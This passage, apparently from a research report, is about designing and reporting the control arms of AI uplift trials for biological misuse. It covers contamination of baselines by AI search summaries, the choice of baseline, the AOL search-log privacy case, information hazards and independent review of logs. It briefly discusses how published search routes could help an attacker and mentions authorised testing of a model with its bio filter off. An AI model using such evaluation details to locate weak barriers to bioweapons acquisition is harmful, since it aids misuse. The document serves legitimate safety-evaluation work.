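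The specialists need to submit the source as well as the answer. In the dental study, participants gave 55 right answers before searching but recorded no evidence for them afterwards. An expert who already knows which part to order would pass the step without showing that the web could have supplied the answer. The expert scores used by Zhang and colleagues are the nearest published comparison, and they have this weakness.

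Including librarians or other skilled searchers without training in the subject would be useful. If specialists find a good page within ten minutes and librarians never do, the search probably depends on knowing the right terms. A model could still help by supplying those terms, even though the page is public.

In the invented trial, 50 controls failed the first step. If the expert search had found suitable pages but 35 of the 50 controls never opened one, most of the failures would seem to be due to missed sources.

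An unsuccessful expert search is less conclusive. If each specialist has a 30 per cent chance of finding an obscure page, three working separately will all miss it about a third of the time. With 100 people in the control arm, one may well find something the specialists missed. The team should therefore check the controls' logs for sources that led to the answer, and add them to the list before deciding that the answer was not on the web.

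## How AI in search results and outside use change the baseline

A control participant in 2026 can get help from an AI model without breaking a rule or noticing it, through search summaries, AI-written pages and AI features on ordinary websites. Some participants may also ask a chatbot at home. Both kinds of help can raise the control arm's success rate and cause the trial to underestimate the uplift.

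### Summaries above the search results

In 2024 Google added AI Overviews, short AI-written answers near the top of many results pages. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found summaries on about 18 per cent of their Google searches. People clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary only about 1 per cent of the time.

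That study can't establish that the summaries reduced clicking, because Google may show them mostly for questions that are quick to answer. The gap remained after the team adjusted for each person's habits and for the length and wording of the query, but length and wording are only rough measures of how easy a question is.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment that avoids this problem. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans used a Chrome extension that recorded their browsing for up to two weeks. The researchers had planned for about 1,500 participants in their registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026). The extension left Google unchanged for one randomly chosen group. For a second group, it removed any AI summary and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational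 search.

Google produced a summary for about 42 per cent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside sites, compared with 0.61 for people whose summaries the extension had removed. The summaries reduced clicks by about 38 per cent and raised the share of searches with no outside click from 54 to 72 per cent. Where Google produced no summary, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is evidence that the summaries caused the difference. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction in clicks at 39.8 per cent.

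The two studies don't show that summaries became more than twice as common in ten months, because their samples differed. The first was designed to represent American adults, and the second consisted of active desktop users from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. But search results can change quickly. Search Engine Journal reports that Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, found summaries for 5 of 98 brand-name searches on 1 July and 63 of 100 on 30 September. Search results could therefore change noticeably during an eight-week laboratory trial.

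Controls in an uplift trial may see AI summaries more often than ordinary users do. Chapekis and colleagues found that these summaries appeared more often for longer queries and for queries that began with a question word, and novices with a technical problem are likely to type both kinds.

Summaries also make a resource log harder to interpret, since control participants who see them will probably open fewer pages even if they learn just as much. A search without a click doesn't show that the summary answered the question, because people leave a results page both when they are satisfied and when they give up. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) notes that neither a click nor its absence has one fixed meaning. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 54 per cent of the affected searches had no outside click even with the summary removed, compared with 72 per cent when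 it was shown. About three-quarters (54/72) of the no-click searches on pages with a summary would therefore probably have ended without an outside click anyway.

### AI text and AI answers on ordinary sites

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24 per cent of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. They analysed 5.1 million pages collected since 2019 and corrected for the errors of AI-detection software. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

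How much AI text control participants read depends on where they look. The share was 11.6 per cent on the most central sites, which many other well-linked sites link to, and 27.5 per cent on the least central. It was also lower on .gov and .edu sites than on .com sites. Someone who relies on university pages will probably see less AI text than someone who uses small businesses' websites. An AI-written page is a poor substitute for a chatbot because the reader can't ask follow-up questions. Some of the pages in the estimate were also written by people and only edited by a model.

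AI features inside ordinary sites are harder to spot. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes an experiment that The Washington Post ran in late 2024, before it launched AI answers in its site search. The newspaper assigned readers by browser cookie. Of the 37,561 readers in the analysis, 10,922 saw an AI answer above the results and the rest saw conventional results. If a journal or laboratory supplier ran a similar test during an uplift trial, two control participants could type the same query into the same site and only one would get an AI answer. A log of page addresses might not show the difference.

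Blocking chatbots doesn't block the AI features in search results. Scale AI and SecureBio's "Web" tab rule deals only with Google's own summaries. Built In's *How to Hide Google AI Overviews From Your Search Results* describes browser extensions that hide the summary automatically and leave the ordinary links in place. Agarwal and Sen's extension also recorded when a summary would have appeared, which would be very useful in a control arm. More than 95 per cent of the people in their two main groups either noticed no change to their search pages or were unsure. But these extensions can't remove AI-written text from the pages people open, and they have no effect on searches people make on a phone at home.

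### How contamination shrinks the difference

Let *p*₁ be the AI arm's success rate and *p*₀ the rate that controls would achieve with no AI help. Suppose a share *c* of controls effectively receive the treatment, meaning that they succeed at the AI arm's rate. The control arm's observed rate is then a mixture:

(1 − *c*)*p*₀ + *c* *p*₁

Subtracting this from *p*₁ gives the observed difference:

*p*₁ − (1 − *c*)*p*₀ − *c* *p*₁ = (1 − *c*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀)

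The observed difference is (1 − *c*) times the true one. Take the rounded success rates from Zhang and colleagues' trial, 5 per cent for controls and 17 per cent for the AI arm, and suppose that these are the true rates without contamination. If a fifth of the controls effectively had the model, their observed rate would be:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 17% = 7.4%

| Share of controls effectively treated (*c*) | Observed control rate | AI-arm rate | Observed difference | Observed ratio |
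|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 17% | 12.0 points | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 6.2% | 17% | 10.8 points | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 7.4% | 17% | 9.6 points | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 9.8% | 17% | 7.2 points | 1.7 |

If a fifth of controls are contaminated (*c* = 0.2), the difference falls by a fifth but the ratio falls by nearly a third. The ratio falls more because the baseline is low, so a few extra successes increase it by a large proportion. If *R* is the true ratio, the observed ratio is *R*/[1 + *c*(*R* − 1)], which cannot exceed 1/*c*. At *c* = 0.2, no model could produce an observed ratio above 5, the level at which Anthropic saw significant additional risk in its threat analysis.

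Contamination also makes the trial less likely to detect an effect. Researchers would need about 100 people in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the true difference between 5 and 17 per cent at the usual 0.05 threshold. They would need about 180 in each arm to have the same chance of detecting the diluted difference.

The formula assumes that contaminated controls get the model's full benefit. A search summary probably gives them less. If it gives them half the benefit, then *c* = 0.2 has the same effect as full contamination of a tenth of the arm, and the ratio is 2.7. The formula also assumes that one control's use of AI doesn't help the others, which may be false if participants talk to each other.

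The formula also assumes that controls who use AI benefit from it as much as everyone else would. Suppose instead that the model helps only 20 per cent of people, raising their success rate by 60 percentage points. The average benefit is still 12 points (0.2 × 60). The trial will show no difference if the controls who use a chatbot are exactly those people, and the full 12 points if a chatbot helps none of the controls who use it.

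Researchers who know *c* can divide the observed difference by (1 − *c*) to recover the true one, as in 9.6/0.8 = 12. The correction is accurate only if the assumptions hold. For example, if *c* is estimated at between 0.1 and 0.3, the true difference would be between 10.7 and 13.7 points, before allowing for sampling error. The correction also widens the confidence interval in proportion, so it can't make a non-significant result significant.

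### Estimating the share from logs

Direct use of a chatbot on a study device is the easiest contamination to count, because the log records the visit. In Active Site's exit survey, 4 of the 76 controls admitted using AI. That would put *c* at about 0.05 if the other controls had used none and all four had received the full benefit.

Summaries are much harder to count. If they appear on 42 per cent of searches and each search is independent, someone who runs ten searches has a more than 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Counting everyone who saw a summary as treated would put *c* close to 1, and dividing by (1 − *c*) would produce an implausibly large effect. A more sensible count would include only people who saw a summary containing the answer to a critical step shortly before they passed that step.

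Even this count has errors in both directions. Some of those people would have found the answer in the first ordinary result, so the summary changed nothing for them. Others got AI help that the log didn't record, perhaps from a friend who had asked a chatbot or from an AI-written page. Detection software can't reliably identify individual AI-written pages. Visokay and colleagues can correct the overall percentage for known error rates, but they can't tell which pages the software misclassified.

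An experiment within the control arm would be more reliable. Researchers could hide summaries for a random half of the controls and compare success between the two halves. This would measure the summaries' effect without estimating *c*, but it would require a larger control arm and cover only the AI that the extension removes.

### A web without AI or today's web

Correcting for dilution makes sense only if the trial is meant to compare AI with no AI. If it is meant to measure what a new model adds to the web as people now use it, a control participant who reads an AI summary is doing what a real novice would do, and removing that person's success from the baseline would be a mistake.

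*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many of the capability thresholds companies use for safety refer to increasing human capabilities without specifying whether the people in the baseline already have AI. Amazon's study, by Gupta and colleagues, is similarly ambiguous. It defines uplift as the improvement over "other publicly available research or tools", which taken literally includes other companies' chatbots. But its examples are internet search, published literature and forums, and its controls had a "traditional search engine".

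The choice can change the result dramatically. In this invented example, 17 per cent of people succeed with the new model:

| What controls have | Control rate | Difference | Ratio | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web without AI | 5% | 12 points | 3.4 | How much protection society needs against AI-assisted misuse |
| Today's web, including AI summaries | 8% | 9 points | 2.1 | Whether access to the model adds to ordinary searching |
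| Today's web and existing chatbots | 14% | 3 points | 1.2 | Whether releasing this model adds to the risk |

The main argument for giving the control group a web without AI is that the trial then measures AI's total effect. Suppose the success rate starts at 5 per cent and each new model raises it by 30 per cent over the models already available. After five releases it would be 18.6 per cent, 3.7 times the original. A company that compared each model with the previous ones would report a ratio of 1.3 every time and might never see a reason for stronger protections. A fixed baseline such as Anthropic's "2023 level online resources" avoids this problem, and it suits governments deciding how much to spend on defences such as screening orders for dangerous DNA.

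However, participants have changed as well as the web. Someone who has used chatbots for years may be out of practice at searching and, without that familiar tool, may do worse than a similar person did in 2023. That would lower the control arm's success rate and exaggerate AI's total effect.

Today's web is the better baseline for a company deciding whether to release one more model. If the company holds its model back, people will still have other models, so the relevant risk is the extra success this model would make possible. The weakness of this argument is that every company can make it at the same time. The result also depends on competitors. If a rival strengthens its safeguards or withdraws a chatbot, the new model's marginal uplift will rise even though the model hasn't changed.

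A company that wants a low uplift estimate has a reason to choose today's web as the baseline, so researchers should specify the baseline before they see any results. With enough participants, a trial can include one control arm that uses today's web and another that uses a web without AI. If it can include only one, researchers should choose the baseline that fits the decision the trial will inform. For example, if the company defined a safety level relative to 2023, a web without AI is the appropriate comparison.

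### How a log goes out of date

Whichever baseline researchers choose, a search log reflects the web only as it was on the days participants used it. Pages later change or disappear, and new ones appear, some with answers that nobody could have found earlier. An analyst who opens a logged address a year later may find an answer that was not there when the participant visited, and wrongly record that page as the participant's source.

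Chapekis and colleagues collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so their figure of 18 per cent is the share of March searches that produced an AI summary in April. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) notes that AI search results also vary between repeats of the same query. It cites an audit by Hu and colleagues for a 33 per cent inconsistency rate in whether a summary appears. That figure needs checking, because Chapekis and colleagues describe what seems to be the same audit as finding inconsistent information in the summaries, not inconsistency in whether they appear. Either way, a trial should save each results page, including the summary's text, when the participant sees it.

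AI search may also speed up the loss of useful pages. Agarwal and Sen argue that publishers who get fewer visits have less reason to produce good material. Their experiment measured clicks over two weeks, so it can't show whether publishers will respond this way. Still, some pages that helped control participants in 2025 may be gone by the time the next control arm runs.

These changes make it risky to reuse old controls. Recruiting a control arm is expensive, so a team with a new model might want to compare it with last year's controls instead. Any change in the web would then look like an effect of the model. The error could go in either direction, since better summaries would raise a new control arm's success rate and lost pages would lower it. Even a small new control arm on the same task would give some idea of how far the baseline had moved.

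### Recruiting people to work without AI

Some people no longer want to be in a control arm, as METR (2026) found when it studied whether AI speeds up experienced software developers. From August 2025, 57 developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. An increasing share of the developers it approached did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those it surveyed, 30 to 50 per cent said they were not submitting some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

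METR estimated that AI reduced working time by 18 per cent for developers who had taken part in its earlier study and by 4 per cent for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the study are those that developers expected AI to help most. A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, offers some support for this. It estimated a 12 per cent speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 per cent overall. METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed to the recruitment problem.

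Biology trials should have less trouble getting participants to work without AI. Their participants are usually novices who attempt a fixed task, so they can't hold back the parts they would rather do with AI. Active Site filled an eight-week control arm in 2025. But people have had another year to get used to using AI since then, and regular chatbot users may be the first to decline to take part.

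If people decline to take part before random assignment, the two arms remain comparable, but the result may not apply to heavy AI users. Controls who drop out after learning their assignment bias the comparison, because nobody in the AI arm had the same reason to leave.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that people object mainly to changes they notice. The group whose summaries were hidden kept the extension about as long as the group with ordinary Google, and was just as satisfied. Many more people left the AI Mode group, and some installed other extensions to get around it. Hiding summaries should therefore cause few participants to drop out of a trial, but they would notice a ban on chatbots and so may be more likely to object to it.

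METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. Most uplift trials already use fixed tasks, and higher pay would probably help with recruitment. Shorter experiments would help less when the task takes weeks, as growing cells does. Researchers can also ask everyone they approach how often they use AI, and report how many people declined because they might have to work without AI.

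## What can be published from a control arm's log

Trials have published very little about what their controls searched for and read, although anyone who doubts a trial's baseline will want to know this. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them. Nine of the studies were public, four were under review, and three were unlikely ever to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. Even the published studies often omit important details of their methods because of safety concerns.

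Researchers have good reasons to withhold a control arm's log. Search queries can identify the person who typed them, even with no name attached, and a record of how someone found dangerous information could help others find it faster.

### The AOL search logs

On or about 31 July 2006, AOL posted a file of its users' searches for researchers to download. According to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006), the file held 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts over three months, or about 32 per account. It looked much like an uplift trial's search log. AOL had replaced the account names with numbers, and each line gave the account number, the query, the time to the second and, if the user had clicked on a result, that result's rank and website.

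All the queries from one account carried the same number, so anyone could read them together. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people called Arnold, and for homes sold in a particular subdivision. New York Times reporters used these searches to find Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that they were hers. EFF, a digital-rights group, published the article among its exhibits, and its own complaint to the Federal Trade Commission reportedly identified 10 to 15 more people. The World Privacy Forum worked out the name and location of someone who was probably a child. The group also pointed out in *AOL Releases The Unfiltered Search Histories Of 657,000-Plus Users* that some queries contained Social Security numbers.

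AOL blamed an internal "screw-up", as Naraine (2006) reported in *AOL Screw-up Causes Search Data Spill*, and took the files down after about a week. By then other people had copied them, and within two days websites let anyone search the data by keyword or user number.

A control participant who runs one search every ten minutes in a 12-hour trial produces 72 queries, more than twice AOL's average. Most will be about the assigned task, so they reveal less about the person's life. But people also check bus times or look up their own names on a study laptop, and someone who knows that a colleague was in a control arm of 76 has only 76 logs to tell apart, far fewer than AOL released. Identifying the colleague's log would link their name to a list of searches about pathogens, which could alarm an employer who didn't know that researchers had set the task. Exact times add to the risk, because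 the owner of a small website could match a logged visit to the site's own records.

Deleting the participant numbers would make people harder to identify, but it would also destroy the sequence that shows how each person reached a critical step. Publishing only counts is much safer. AOL also posted 20,000 queries from 2004 that about ten people had sorted into 20 topics. The number of queries in each topic would, on its own, have shown something about what people search for, at almost no risk to the users.

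### Consent to monitoring

A trial that monitors study devices must tell participants if their searches might be published, which AOL's privacy policy never did. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to get approval from an ethics board and to tell participants about the logging and what will happen to the data. Participants should have to agree actively, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count, and researchers should check that they have understood. A team that wants to hide the monitoring so that people behave naturally needs the board's approval for the deception and must explain it to participants afterwards.

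Researchers who give participants study laptops or phones need to tell them which programs are recording, whether the recording includes passwords or private messages, and when it stops. They also need to ask participants not to use personal accounts on those devices.

The same guideline recommends separate consent for different uses of the data. A participant could then let the study team read their log but refuse to share it with a government institute, which is a reasonable choice when the searches concern weapons. But the shared logs would no longer represent the whole arm. If 80 of 100 controls agree to share, and the 20 who refuse include most of those who secretly used a chatbot, contamination will look much rarer in the shared logs than it was. The team should therefore calculate its published totals from everyone's logs and ask for consent to that before the trial starts.

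Another guideline in the paper is that researchers should put de-identified data on each participant in a public repository. That is good practice for test scores and survey answers, but removing names is not enough to de-identify a search log. In 2006, AOL released search logs with usernames replaced by numbers, and reporters identified one user from her queries. Participants may also want to withdraw their data later, and researchers can't recall a file once others have copied it.

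### A successful search as a guide

Participants' consent can't settle the second problem, because a dangerous log mostly puts other people at risk. The washing-machine log described earlier had four lines, but the next owner with the same fault would need only two: page 31 of the manual and the parts seller's page. A log of a successful search for dangerous knowledge could offer a similar shortcut. Every page in it might be public, but readers could see which few of perhaps hundreds were useful and which were dead ends. If researchers also published the scores, readers would know whose log to follow.

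The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* calls this kind of danger an information hazard. It also warns of attention hazards, where a report increases the risk by making people aware of a form of misuse. The Forum sorts information into three tiers: public, shared among trusted networks, and private. It would publish participants' performance and backgrounds but keep the detailed methods of uplift studies out of the public tier. It doesn't mention control arms' search logs, but they would presumably stay out of the public tier too.

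Under the Forum's scheme, the right tier for some findings depends on the results. That makes sense for a newly discovered weakness in a model, but it would cause two problems for control arms. The logs that best support the claim that "it is on the internet" come from controls who succeeded, and those are the most dangerous logs to publish. If teams released logs only when controls failed, readers would underestimate how useful the web is. Readers who knew about the policy could also infer from a missing log that the controls had done well. Teams can avoid both problems by deciding what to publish before they see any results, and publishing the same items whatever the results.

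### What STREAM asks for

The first version of *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for benchmarks in six categories, ranging from the threat a test is meant to represent to how the company interpreted the results. The criteria don't cover human uplift studies, but an appendix gives provisional guidance on these studies, based on interviews with people who have run them.

The appendix recommends reporting how the team chose the task, recruited participants and dealt with rule-breaking. It also discusses contamination in control groups, the difficulty of defining "internet only", and pay. Real attackers may be highly motivated, so participants may need bonuses to try equally hard, but bonuses also give control participants a reason to cheat. In a shared laboratory, one person's mistake can ruin another's samples, which would lower scores for reasons unrelated to what anyone could find online.

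Under STREAM, evaluators who compare a model with a human group on a benchmark should state how long people had and which resources they could use. A control arm needs the same description. Neither the benchmark criteria nor the appendix covers which resources people actually used, so a company could follow all of STREAM without revealing whether its control participants opened any papers.

Under STREAM, a company can leave hazardous details out of its public report without losing credit if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party confirms this in a statement.

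No second version of STREAM appears to have come out. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the first version with reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully or in part. No report met any of the other seven. For example, none stated concretely which results would have proved its conclusions wrong. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison shows what companies reported before the standard existed rather than how well they followed it. The assessors had helped to write the standard, though they asked the companies to dispute any marks that seemed unfair. They left out uplift studies, so nobody seems to have checked whether companies follow STREAM's guidance on those.

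### A minimum that is safe to publish

The table below lists six items that a trial could publish without releasing any queries or page addresses. The figures are invented and extend the earlier example trial, in which 50 of the 100 controls passed the first step.

| Item | Invented example | What readers can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | Median 64 per person; middle half between 35 and 110 | Whether controls made a serious effort |
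| Time by resource type | Papers 38%, videos 21%, supplier pages 17%, forums 9%, other 15% | What "internet only" meant in practice |
| Controls passing each step | 50, 25 and 10 of 100 | Where controls got stuck |
| Routes to each step | Step 1: 20 by supplier pages, 15 by papers, 15 by videos or forums | Whether there were several ways past the step |
| Detected AI use | 3 people on study devices; 4 more in the exit survey | How far contamination may have raised the baseline |
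| Missing data | No log for 4 people; recording paused for 6% of working time | How much the other figures might be wrong |

These items would answer several questions that the published trials leave open. OpenAI wrote that step-by-step methods could be found with a quick search, and a route table would have shown how many of its controls had found any. Anthropic's ratios depend heavily on a control score of about 25 per cent, which a reader would trust less if the median control had run only five searches in two days. Active Site has published some of these items, including results by step, but not the routes.

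The table should include missing data because a gap in the log can be mistaken for evidence that nothing happened. If a tenth of control participants turned off recording when they opened a chatbot, "no AI use detected" would be accurate but badly misleading.

Small counts need careful handling because they can help identify participants. In the invented trial, ten people passed the first step by watching videos and five by reading forums. Combining the two groups would hide the forum figure, but leaving it blank would not, because anyone could subtract the counts for the other routes from 50. A publisher would need to take similar care with the five controls who completed every core task in Active Site's trial, because other participants may remember who they were.

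### How much a table gives away

Even a table like this could help an attacker. Suppose 90 of 100 controls pass the first step of a task but only three pass the second. An attacker would learn that the first step is a weak barrier and that they should spend their money on an expert for the second. A route table might also show that most people got past a barrier by using suppliers' pages.

Defenders could use the same figures to press suppliers to remove unnecessary detail, or to concentrate on protecting the second step, but they can get the figures privately. A stronger argument for publication is that companies have an interest in the result, since a generous baseline makes uplift look smaller and may spare them expensive protections. If outsiders can't see how a control arm worked, they have to trust the company's baseline. STREAM cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying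 data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

The best balance probably depends on the task. For harmless stand-ins, such as growing ordinary cells, the full table seems safe. For a written plan to acquire a weapon, a team could number the steps without naming them and combine the routes across all steps. Readers would then know, for example, that half the passes came through papers, but not which steps the papers had helped with. Some specialists could still guess what the steps were, so someone outside the team should check the table before it is published.

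### Who could see the rest

Outside reviewers could examine the complete log in a secure room and leave with only their conclusions. AI companies already give outsiders other kinds of sensitive access. In April 2026, SecureBio spent a week testing early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter off. A log review would be simpler in some ways, because the reviewers could rebuild the published table from the raw records and retrace a random sample of routes. If they retraced 60 routes and found no errors, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all routes were wrong.

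The reviewers should be people who did not design the trial or supply its participants. That rules out many of the best-qualified candidates, since the field is small and the same few groups appear in study after study. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found a similar problem in leading companies' safety frameworks, which sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

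Government institutes can handle secret material, and they could compare control arms from several companies, which no single company can do. If every company's controls struggled at the same step, that would be much better evidence than the same result from one small trial. The public would still see only a summary, and some participants might refuse to let a government read their searches.

STREAM also suggests setting up an expert advisory board to consult while planning and running a study. A board is well placed to approve in advance the list of items to publish, and to stop a team from dropping one because the result was awkward. But the team usually chooses the board's members, so it is a poor substitute for an outside check of the log.

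The reviewers' public statement has to be specific, whoever they are. Readers learn almost nothing from "We reviewed the control data and have no concerns." In a useful statement, the reviewers would report how many logs they saw, how many were missing, whether they could reproduce the table, and whether anything they could not disclose would change a reader's view of the baseline.
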